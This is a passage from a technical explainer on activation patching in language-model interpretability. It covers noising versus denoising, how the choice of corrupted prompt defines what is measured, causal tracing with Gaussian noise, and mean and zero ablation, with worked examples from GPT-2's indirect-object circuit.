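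Noising one component at a time gives zero effect under both overdetermination and preemption, but denoising can distinguish them. Overdetermination is the OR gate, so denoising finds both components. For preemption, let A be the main component and B a backup that switches on only when the prompt is clean and A is off. B is off in the clean run because A is on, and off in the corrupted run because the prompt is corrupted. Patching B in either direction therefore changes nothing, and both of its indirect effects are zero. A has a pure indirect effect of 1 and a total indirect effect of 0, so denoising finds A but misses B.

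Backup components in real models usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues, known as the Hydra effect, that other components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the original component usually remains visible, since the other 30% can still be large. But it may rank far lower than its normal contribution would place it.

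A component can also appear sufficient but unnecessary without any backup or interaction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that, in a purely additive model, patching any one of several components can flip the model's decision even though ablating any one of them does not. Something similar happens when a component is noised instead of ablated. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of two equal contributions, each 3.0 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one. Patching one clean contribution into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 2.5, which flips its sign, while patching one corrupted contribution into the clean run lowers it from 6.0 to 2.5, which does not.

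| Run | Logit difference | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | right |
| Corrupted | −1.0 | wrong |
| One component denoised | 2.5 | right |
| One component noised | 2.5 | right |

Both of each component's indirect effects on the logit difference are 3.5, half the total effect of 7.0, and there is no interaction. But if the researcher scores only whether the model prefers the right answer, each component looks like one input to an OR gate, because denoising it restores the answer and noising it leaves the answer correct. The apparent gate comes from the scoring threshold at zero. It is therefore worth checking the underlying logits before inferring redundancy from a yes-or-no result.

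### Necessary for which effect

Dependence is not always transitive, so some components affect another component without affecting the output. Mueller illustrates this with a philosophers' example in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived if it had never moved.

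Mueller cites conditions under which counterfactual dependence is transitive. For a chain of three variables, one sufficient set of conditions is that every path from the first to the last passes through the middle one, and that the first can give the middle one any of its possible values. Mueller expects these conditions to fail for most heads and neurons because many paths bypass them. Every path could pass through the whole residual stream after a layer, but that variable is too coarse to explain much.

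This affects which features a circuit search finds. An earlier study examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, predicts the next number in a numbered list. It found a feature in one of the attention layers that promotes the next item, but the circuit contained nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's own activation as the output measure instead of the logit difference. The new circuit contained a chain of earlier features that responded first to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.

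These earlier features help produce the succession feature, even though the first search did not find that they had a large enough effect on the final answer. The second search also found features that respond inside numbered citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than the mechanism. Requiring an effect on the output is reasonable when deciding which components to remove from a model, but understanding how the model computes an intermediate result also requires measuring effects on that result.

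### Heads in the indirect object circuit

GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task contains heads that look important in only one patching direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both indirect effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. They ranked the heads in each direction and compared the rankings with the roles Wang and colleagues had identified.

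The comparison also includes Previous Token heads, which copy information about a word to the next position, and Induction heads, which use that information to detect a repeated name. Together they do much the same job as the Duplicate Token heads, but through a different mechanism.

| Heads | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) | 1 | 12 | −2.281 |
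| Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 | negative |
| Nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 | positive |

L9H9 has a pure indirect effect of 2.575 and a total indirect effect of 0.294. Denoising it multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 13, while noising it divides them by only about 1.3. As with the neuron in the Nobel circuit, L9H9's clean output already reflects what earlier heads computed, so patching it in carries the right name into a run whose prompt doesn't contain that name. When L9H9 is noised in the clean run, other heads still supply the name. A researcher who noised one head at a time would therefore rank L9H9, the strongest Name Mover, below several heads that only help detect the repetition.

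Denoising leads to the opposite mistake with those detection heads. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, including nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, an Induction head with a pure indirect effect of just 0.020. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for these heads to work on. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", which is probably another reason why restoring the heads' clean signal has so little effect. That signal helps later heads move attention away from the repeated name, but moving attention among three other names cannot do much to favour "Mary" over "John".

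Reading a negative interaction as an OR gate and a positive one as an AND gate is unreliable, as the backup heads show. If their negative interactions came from redundancy with the Name Movers, noising the Name Movers should make the backups more important. For three of the four backups that behave like Name Movers, it changed their noising effect by at most 0.02. Head L10H2, another backup, has an interaction of only −0.07, but it is a clearer case of a backup than those three because noising the Name Movers raised its noising effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

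Positive interactions are just as ambiguous. The detection heads behave like inputs to an AND gate. The two Negative Name Movers also have positive interactions, but they lower the logit of the correct name in both settings, with pure indirect effects of −0.8 and −1.6. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute their positive interactions to other heads that partly oppose them when active. A researcher has to patch other components at the same time to find the cause of an interaction's sign.

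### Using both directions to separate the gates

Since noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, running both should reveal which gate a component belongs to. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* turns this into a procedure for the connections between components, called edges. A standard search method first finds one circuit by noising and another by denoising. The procedure then sorts the edges by the circuits that contain them:

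- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found in both directions belong to additive gates.

The experiments used GPT-2 small on the IOI, Greater-Than and grammatical agreement tasks, with three search methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal has a large effect. EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients. EdgePruning learns which edges it can switch off together.

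In a first check on the IOI task, the researchers removed one or two edges feeding into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND gates, removing two edges changed it about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect, and for additive gates, removing two had considerably more effect than removing one. These results fit the theory, but part of the agreement follows from how the edges were classified. The procedure assigns an edge to an OR gate partly because noising it alone had little effect, so a small effect from removing one such edge is not independent evidence.

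Two other results are harder to explain by selection. At sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, as we would expect if noising had left out alternative routes. Circuits found with both directions were also more reproducible. Across 30 random seeds, IOI circuits of 5,000 edges from EdgePruning differed from one another by about 510 fewer edges when the search used both directions, while those from EAP differed by only about 15 fewer. A search that uses noising alone needs to keep only one edge of an OR gate, and which edge it keeps can depend on the starting conditions.

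The gates also match what is known about the IOI heads. AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions, such as Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads that feed an Induction head. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several Induction heads that feed one S-Inhibition head. But the proportions of each kind of gate depended heavily on the search method, so we can't take them as a property of GPT-2 small. ACDC found similar numbers of AND, OR and additive edges, while additive edges were far more common with EdgePruning.

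Circuits found with both directions also reproduced the model's output, which is the usual test of a circuit, only about as well as those found by noising. Both did better than circuits found by denoising. The paper describes its contribution as mainly theoretical for this reason. The test favours noising by design, because a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the output.

The proofs behind the procedure make the strong assumptions that each gate has two inputs, that each input is either present or absent, and that the receiving component acts directly on the output. The predictions hold in the study's toy transformer, which has two heads and a one-dimensional residual stream and satisfies these assumptions by construction. In a trained model, effects vary by degree, so a component's classification can depend on the threshold. A component with indirect effects of 1.5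 and 2.0 counts as additive at a threshold of 1.0 but as part of an AND gate at 1.8.

The procedure reduces this problem by requiring the noising and denoising circuits to have equal numbers of edges. If one circuit is much larger, it contains additive edges that the other lacks, which the procedure misclassifies as AND or OR edges. The researchers tested this with a noising circuit of 100 edges and denoising circuits of 60 to 140, and found that errors of both kinds were acceptably low when the sizes were about equal. But equal sizes are a practical choice, and a real circuit may not have as many AND edges as OR edges.

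The three gates also lack negation, so they cannot describe a backup that switches on when another component switches off. Methods that score edges separately, such as EAP, can leave such a backup out of both circuits.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) later applied the same framework to larger models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, to study whether circuits for different tasks conflict during further training. Two tasks may use the same edge, but a task can do without that edge if it belongs to an OR gate in the task's circuit. The paper therefore translated each circuit into a logical formula and used a solver to count the requirements that could not all be met at once.

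They also found that circuits changed substantially while the models trained, especially in the attention layers. On a gender task, many important components changed even though the model's accuracy was above 85% from the start. So a component that is necessary before fine-tuning may not be necessary afterwards, even if the model could already do the task.

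## How the corrupted prompt fixes what is measured

A natural effect is the effect of a particular change of input. A drug's effect compared with a placebo differs from its effect compared with an older drug, so a trial has to specify the comparison. In activation patching, the corrupted prompt is the comparison. Changing this prompt changes the estimand, the quantity the experiment is meant to measure, even if the clean prompt, the mediator M and the output measure stay the same.

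The corrupted prompt has three roles:

- It sets the total effect, Y(clean) − Y(corrupted), which the direct and indirect effects divide.
- It sets the mediator's corrupted value, which noising inserts and denoising replaces.
- It sets the background in denoising, because the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt.

Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces only M's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. M's total indirect effect, Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)), is therefore the same for any two corrupted prompts that give M the same activation. Its pure indirect effect can still differ between them, because denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and patches in M's clean activation.

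### The same heads under five corruptions

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters. The four S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer the Name Mover heads away from the repeated name. They could do this with information about which name is repeated, where it first occurs, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues noised the heads with activations from five kinds of corrupted prompt. The examples below correspond to the clean prompt "John and Mary … John", for which the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". This difference averages 3.55 across clean prompts.

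| Corrupted prompt | Repeated name | Its first position | Total effect | Logit difference after noising | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | unrelated | same | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Mary and John … Mary | the other name | same | 7.10 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Mary and John … John | same | changed | 0 | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Bob and Alice … Alice | unrelated | changed | 3.55 | −1.96 | 5.51 |
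| John and Mary … Mary | the other name | changed | 7.10 | −3.16 | 6.71 |

The total effects are approximate averages that follow from how the sentences were generated. Making "John" the right answer reverses the sign of the logit difference, and using two unrelated names brings it to about zero. Swapping the first two names doesn't change it on average, because the dataset contains both orders.

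The total indirect effect of the same four heads ranges from 1.10 to 6.71 across corrupted prompts. As a share of the total effect, it is 25% for "Mary and John … Mary" and 155% for "Bob and Alice … Alice". The share of the IOI effect that these heads carry is therefore defined only for a given corruption.

Wang and colleagues found that the sum of a position signal and a name signal predicts the noised outputs well, with an average error of 7% of the baseline. The position signal contributes 2.31 when it is correct and −2.31 when it is inverted. The name signal contributes 0.99 when correct, −0.99 when inverted and nothing when the name is unrelated. The position signal therefore has a larger effect than the name signal on what these heads pass on.

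When the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John … John", the total effect is zero but the S-Inhibition heads' total indirect effect is 4.54. The model's output barely changes because "Mary" is the right answer on both prompts. On the corrupted prompt, these heads carry the information that the repeated name came second. "Mary" comes second in the clean prompt, so inserting this signal there steers the Name Movers away from the right answer. The pure direct effect must therefore be about −4.54, so the change in the heads and the change in the name order cancel in the ordinary corrupted run.

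This example shows that a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same answer can still reveal a mechanism if the researcher reports the indirect effect itself. A common rule of thumb is to avoid such pairs. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that can generate corrupted prompts automatically, for example by replacing a named person or place with another. It warns users against searching for circuits with a corruption that leaves the answer unchanged, on the grounds that the pair carries no signal. The warning is sensible when scores are shares of the total effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

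### Components that the contrast leaves unchanged

If M has the same activation on both prompts, patching replaces a value with an identical one, so both indirect effects are zero however much the task depends on M.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which a model completes with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which it completes with "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It can't find components that recognise a political leader, or that make the model answer with a country, if they behave the same way on both prompts, even though the model may be unable to answer without them.

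A different corrupted prompt can reveal components that this one misses. To find where the model represents the language of the prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing "The Colosseum is in" with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro". To find what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls, they suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". Both of these prompts mention the same landmark, so patching between them does not pick out components that only identify the Colosseum.

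A contrast designed to produce a null result can also be informative. Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads with activations from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after, which suggests that the heads' position signal does not depend on how far into the text the names appear.

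### Corrupting the indirect object task

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Each changes some properties of the sentence and keeps others fixed.

| Change | Example | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace names but keep the repetition | Alice and Bob … Alice | which names appear | which position holds the repeated name |
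| Swap the names' roles | John and Mary … Mary | the indirect object and its position | the first two names and their order |
| Swap the names throughout | Mary and John … Mary | the indirect object | its position |
| Replace one name to remove the repetition | John and Mary … Alice | whether a name repeats | the other two names |
| Replace all three names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | the names and whether one repeats | the sentence structure |

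Heimersheim and Nanda describe the third change as moving the names while keeping their roles as subject and indirect object, but in their example the indirect object changes from "Mary" to "John". Keeping the roles would give "Mary and John … John", where the indirect object is still "Mary" but in a different position. Because words such as "swap" are ambiguous, a paper should print an example of each corrupted prompt.

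Recent papers use the same name for the task but corrupt its prompts in different ways. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces the second "John" with a third name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) swaps the subject and the indirect object. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has eight corrupted versions of every sentence. It uses the third-name version to test methods that search for circuits, and versions with swapped names to test methods that search for a particular variable inside the model.

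Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces one of the original names with a random one, they say, the experiment studies how the model chooses the indirect object over a random name, which is narrower than studying how the model produces the indirect object at all.

The pure indirect effect also depends on which names the corrupted prompt keeps. Both "John and Mary … Alice" and "Alice and Bob … Charlie" remove the repetition, but only the first still contains "John" and "Mary". The heads that detect the repetition have almost no pure indirect effect when all three names are replaced, but might therefore have a larger one when only the last name is replaced.

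### Three edits in the gender-bias study

Vig and colleagues used three edits, each isolating something different. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" changes the gender the word suggests but also removes the occupation. The activation of a component that represents medical work could therefore differ between these prompts, and the component would have an indirect effect if it influenced the choice of pronoun.

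Replacing "nurse" with "person" removes the occupation without specifying a gender, so it might have served as a control for the loss of the occupation in the "man" edit. But Vig and colleagues measured a different output for the "person" edit, the probability of "they". Subtracting its effects from those of the "man" edit would therefore give a difference that reflects both the change in input and the change in what was measured.

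The third edit replaces "she" with "he" in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and leaves both occupations in place. GPT-2 passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so every activation before the pronoun is the same on both prompts. If a component at "nurse" stores the association between nurses and women, its indirect effect under this edit is exactly zero. Patching with this edit can show how the model uses the pronoun to choose between the nurse and the farmer, but not where it first represents the stereotype about either.

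None of these edits changes only the stereotype, because the model learned it in training and no word in the prompt stands for it alone. A closer contrast might replace "nurse" with "mechanic", so that both prompts name an occupation. This would also change the kind of work, but averaging over many pairs of occupations would make the result depend less on any one pair.

### Two corruptions compared on one task

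Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied two corruptions to the IOI task and ranked the attention heads by their pure and total indirect effects under each. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with three different ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15 when they replaced all the names.

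Their explanation is that swapping names keeps the prompts more similar, which tightens the curvature bound on the interaction. But averaging also cancels the interaction when the names are fully swapped, because the dataset draws names at random and each pair of prompts is as likely as its reverse. The two averages should then agree apart from sampling error, even if the interaction is large on individual prompts. Measuring how large it is would require averaging its absolute size over pairs.

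These correlations compare patching directions within each corruption and do not measure how similar the rankings are between corruptions. With three different names, the Induction head L5H5 has the second-largest total indirect effect of all 144 heads, but with swapped names, it and the other three Induction heads all fall outside the top 26.

An earlier result from Wang and colleagues probably explains why. They patched the Induction and Duplicate Token heads together, using sentences that differed either in the repeated name or in its position. Compared with the drop in logit difference from patching the S-Inhibition heads, the drop was less than 8% as large when only the name changed and at least 88% as large when the position changed. The Induction and Duplicate Token heads mainly signal where the repeated name first occurred. If the corruption turns "John and Mary … John" into "Mary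 and John … Mary", that position stays the same, and so does most of their signal.

By the same reasoning, "John and Mary … Mary" should reveal the Induction heads, because the repeated name is now the second name mentioned rather than the first. This corruption could also be called a name swap. For these heads, which of the two swaps is used may matter more than whether the corruption introduces new names.

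### Moving the letter or the content of an answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must choose an answer and give the letter that labels it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied these steps with two corruptions. Suppose the right answer is "white", labelled A, and the next option is "grey", labelled B. Both corruptions change the right letter from A to B. One swaps the letters, so the list begins "(B) white, (A) grey". The other swaps the contents, so the list begins "(A) grey, (B) white".

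Wong and colleagues denoised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the line breaks after the options. They measured the share of the total effect that each patch restored, using the logit for the clean answer's letter. This share is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect.

Some patches replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, while others replaced only its component along a direction that a linear probe had learned for telling correct options from incorrect ones. Because the corruption separates "white" from the letter A, the researchers tried two targets for the activation from the clean option "(A) white": the option with the same content and the option with the same letter.

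| Model | What moved | Whole stream, matched by content | Whole stream, matched by letter | Probe direction, matched by content | Probe direction, matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | letters | 1.02 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Llama | contents | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | letters | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen | contents | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Under both corruptions and in both models, patching the probe direction worked only when the researchers matched options by letter. Patching the whole stream gave less consistent results. In Llama, matching by letter restored 94% of the effect when the corruption moved the letters, but only 18% when it moved the contents. Wong and colleagues suggest that overwriting the whole stream in an option with different content creates a mismatch with the surrounding text. Qwen did not show this drop, so the two models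 may store their summaries of the options differently.

The researchers also patched directions from another probe, which identified the winning option among all four. With either corruption, these patches had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. Both contrasts therefore place the state that controls the answer letter at the end of the prompt.

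Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option by its content and later connect it to a letter. Their evidence for the early stage is that probes could decode the position of the winning content from the middle layers after the last option, while the letter became readable only near the answer. Patching at that earlier point had a weak effect, but this does not rule out a causal role for the information there, because later token positions in the corrupted run can still draw on the altered options directly.

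### Narrow and broad contrasts

A narrow contrast changes one property of the prompt, which makes an effect easier to interpret. For example, *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B on an in-context learning task, in which the model had to infer from examples in its prompt that it should capitalise words. When the corruption disrupted the rule but kept the example answers capitalised, the model's wrong answers were still capitalised words. When the corruption disrupted the type of answer, the model produced other tokens. Replacing all the examples with random words would have combined these two failures.

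Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a network, and point out that they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. In the Nobel circuit, for example, denoising the head was enough once the corrupted prompt kept the word "Peace". Noising breaks the behaviour at fewer places because fewer activations differ between the prompts.

Changing only one property is not always possible. In "The key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor with the opposite number. Changing "key" to "keys" would change the correct verb form but also remove the conflict with the distractor. *Circuit Condensation* therefore changes the number of both nouns. This preserves the conflict, but the activation of a component that responds only to the distractor now also differs between the prompts.

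Broad contrasts reveal more components but make it harder to tell what causes their effects. Replacing all three names in an IOI prompt changes which names are available, whether one repeats and where the repetition first occurs, so a head's effect could come from any of these changes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend broad contrasts for checking a proposed circuit, because the corruption should vary everything the circuit is supposed to process. The researcher then noises every component outside the circuit and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour.

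Changing the corruption doesn't always lead to a different mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four corruptions in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, as the models detected repeated segments. One corruption substituted amino acids using BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily they replace one another in related proteins, and another masked them. The four circuits shared a core of components. The BLOSUM circuits were mostly contained in the others, some of which were larger. The paper concludes that the corruption affected the circuit's size more than the underlying mechanism.

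Several narrow contrasts together can show what a broader one measures. For the S-Inhibition heads, switching to an unrelated repeated name gives a total indirect effect of 1.10, and changing the repeated name's position gives 4.54. These add up to 5.64, close to the 5.51 that Wang and colleagues found when they made both changes. The name and its position therefore contribute almost independently. If the sum had been far from the joint effect, neither narrow contrast would have been a reliable guide to the broader one.

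### Stating the estimand

A patching result needs four pieces of information before another researcher can tell what it estimates.

1. **The distribution of prompt pairs.** State the templates, the words that fill them, any examples left out, and the rule that gives each clean prompt its corrupted partner. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between the circuits for different templates of the same task, so a result for one template may not hold for another. The pairing rule matters even when the prompts are the same. For arithmetic, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* pairs each problem with a random other problem, so its effects average over many different changes of numbers.

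2. **The reference prompt.** State which prompt the patched run uses and whether the result is the pure or the total indirect effect. If the result is a share, give the total effect as well, so that readers can see whether the denominator is close to zero.

3. **The mediator and its token position.** State which activation the patch replaces and where. An attention head's output differs from its attention weights, and a patch at one word differs from a patch at every word. If the corruption moves words, explain how positions in the two prompts correspond, as Wong and colleagues did by matching options by content or by letter.

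4. **The output measure.** State which tokens it compares. In *MIB*, the logit difference compares the right answers to the clean and corrupted prompts. Under that definition, a different corruption can change the output measure as well as the input.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a researcher can find a different circuit for the same model and task by changing how they divide the network into parts, which activations they replace or what values they insert.

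A full statement for one head in GPT-2 small might read: "We paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with a prompt that had the same template and three unrelated names. Noising head L5H5 at every token position lowered the logit difference between the indirect object and the subject by 1.08 on average." The average should come with a measure of its spread across pairs, because it can poorly describe what a head does on any particular pair. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect was larger than the size of its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

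## Corruption by noise, means and zeros instead of a prompt

Writing a good corrupted prompt takes work, and for some tasks no edit keeps the tokens lined up with those of the clean prompt. Researchers therefore often add random noise to the input instead, or overwrite the mediator M with zeros or with its average over a dataset.

The result is still a natural effect only if M's corrupted value is the one it takes on some input. If the researcher sets the value directly, there may be no input that produces it, and the experiment resembles Pearl's controlled setting, where every patient takes a prescribed dose of aspirin.

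| Substitute | Corrupted value of M | Natural effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Another real prompt | its value on that prompt | yes |
| Prompts drawn at random (resampling) | its value on each of them | yes, averaged over the prompts |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings | its value on the noisy input | yes, but of the noise |
| Dataset mean | a fixed average | generally no |
| Zeros | a fixed vector | generally no |

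### Noise as a treatment

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which a researcher adds to the embedding vectors of the key words before running the rest of the network as usual. (This is unrelated to "noising", which is a direction of patching.) Every component takes some value on the noisy input, so all four forward passes exist, with the noisy input in place of the corrupted prompt. The identities between the effects also hold, provided that the researcher uses the same draw of noise throughout.

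Adding noise instead of swapping the prompt changes the treatment. Swapping "Space Needle" for "Colosseum" misses any component that only detects whether a landmark is present, because both are landmarks. Noise turns the name into vectors that match no word, which may also disrupt that component and give it an indirect effect.

### Causal tracing

This kind of corruption became well known through causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", they did the following:

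1. Run the prompt and store every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at each layer and position.
2. Run it again with noise on the subject, "Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state to its stored clean value.
4. Subtract the probability of "Seattle" in step 2 from its probability in step 3.

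Meng and colleagues called this gain the indirect effect. It is a denoising effect, so in the terms used here it is the pure indirect effect with the noisy input as the reference.

They averaged their results across 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect. The effect at this earlier site was a new finding, while the large effects just before the answer were unsurprising.

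Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early site worked through the MLPs. They restored a state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The experiment measures a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense, and the results suggest that the early states act through the MLPs above them.

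The estimand depends on the amount of noise. Reducing the noise from three standard deviations to one made the total effect too small for tracing to work well. Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings produced smaller effects than the original noise, but they were still large enough to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is very sensitive to the noise level, because the model can still recover the right answer at slightly lower levels. They report that researchers rarely used the method by 2024.

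### Noise compared with token replacement

Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise and real prompts lead to the same conclusions. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts from the facts Meng and colleagues used. They then restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, several adjacent layers at a time.

The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but that peak barely stood out under token replacement. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

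Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are illusory. Noise also does not always produce more concentrated effects than token replacement, which concentrated them more on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With noise, patching tests which states help the model recover a fact when the subject is unreadable, whereas with replacement it tests which states switch the model from one readable subject to another.

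They also compared the methods on 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Token replacement changed the second "John" to "Mary", while the other method added noise to the second "John". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. With the probability of the right name as the output, the methods detected these heads:

| Heads | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
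|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative Name Movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate Token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The two sets of heads also differed under the other output measures Zhang and Nanda tried. Neither method came close to finding the whole circuit. When they corrupted the first two names instead of the third, almost every variant found all three Name Movers, so the choice of word to corrupt can matter as much as the method of corruption.

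Noise also gave the wrong sign for head 10 in layer 0, a Duplicate Token head, which appeared to harm the model's performance. The head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first had largely disappeared, probably because a head in the first layer receives the noisy vectors directly.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that didn't occur in training, and they looked for signs of this in the Name Movers. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under token replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles swapped. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered 104% of the total effect on the logit difference under token replacement, but only 49% under noise.

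They call this evidence tentative, and part of it may have a less alarming explanation. If the second "John" is unreadable, no name repeats, and even a model working normally should not strongly favor either name. A real prompt such as "John and Mary … Alice" might split the attention in the same way. Comparing noise with that prompt would help separate the harm done by unfamiliar vectors from the loss of the repetition. The same objection applies to the evidence from the disturbed head in layer 0, which also has no repetition to detect.

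Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever it is possible, and noise only where no suitable replacement of equal length exists.

### Setting the mediator to a constant

Zero ablation replaces M with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over some set of prompts. Researchers usually apply either method in a run on the clean prompt and report how far the output falls.

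This resembles Pearl's controlled direct effect but differs from it in one respect. The controlled direct effect changes the treatment while the mediator stays at a fixed value z:

Controlled direct effect = Y(clean, M = z) − Y(corrupted, M = z)

In the earlier example, the clean output was 3.0 and the corrupted output was −1.0. If setting M to zero changes these to 2.2 and −1.4, the controlled direct effect at zero is 2.2 − (−1.4) = 3.6. An ablation study would report 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8, which is the effect of setting M to zero on the clean prompt. This is not a direct effect, because the prompt stays the same. It is also not the indirect effect of changing the prompt, because the corrupted prompt would have given M some other value.

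Wang and colleagues' study of the IOI circuit disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that no input produces such an average, so the procedure defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction. One can still compute a similar difference of differences with M = z in place of M(corrupted), but it does not split the total effect, because the output of the ordinary corrupted run is no longer one of its four terms.

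*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation, like resampling, removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. Zero ablation also deletes whatever stays constant, such as a vector that helps with grammar on every IOI prompt, so the output may fall for reasons unrelated to names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* relies mainly on zero ablation but calls zero an arbitrary value, and it repeats its main experiments with means over the corrupted prompts as a check.

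### Averaging activations and averaging outputs

Mean ablation may look like a cheap way to average over many corrupted prompts, but the two procedures average at different points:

- Resampling runs the model once for each corrupted prompt q and averages the outputs: average of Y(clean, M(q)).
- Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the model once: Y(clean, average of M(q)).

Suppose M is a single number, +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and the output is Y = M², so the clean output is 1. Resampling replaces M with +1 or −1, which leaves the output at 1, so M's total indirect effect is zero. Mean ablation replaces M with its mean, 0, which gives an output of 0 and an apparent effect of 1.

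Mean ablation thus attributes the entire output to M, while resampling attributes none of it to M. The output does depend on M's size, but M has the same size on every prompt, so the dependence appears only when M is set to a value that no prompt produces.

The two procedures agree when the output is a straight-line function of M. With Y = 2 + 3M, resampling gives 5 or −1, which average to 2, and inserting the mean of 0 also gives 2. For a curved function, the gap between the procedures is approximately

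½ × (second derivative of Y with respect to M) × (variance of M)

In the example, this is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which is exact because the function is quadratic. A mean-ablation result is therefore close to the average natural effect if M varies little across the corrupted prompts, or if the later layers respond almost linearly to M.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a third kind of constant, one that minimizes the model's loss. If the right output in the example is always 1, this constant is +1 or −1, and ablation doesn't increase the loss. Here it gives the same result as resampling, but the researcher still chooses the constant instead of taking it from the model's response to a particular prompt.

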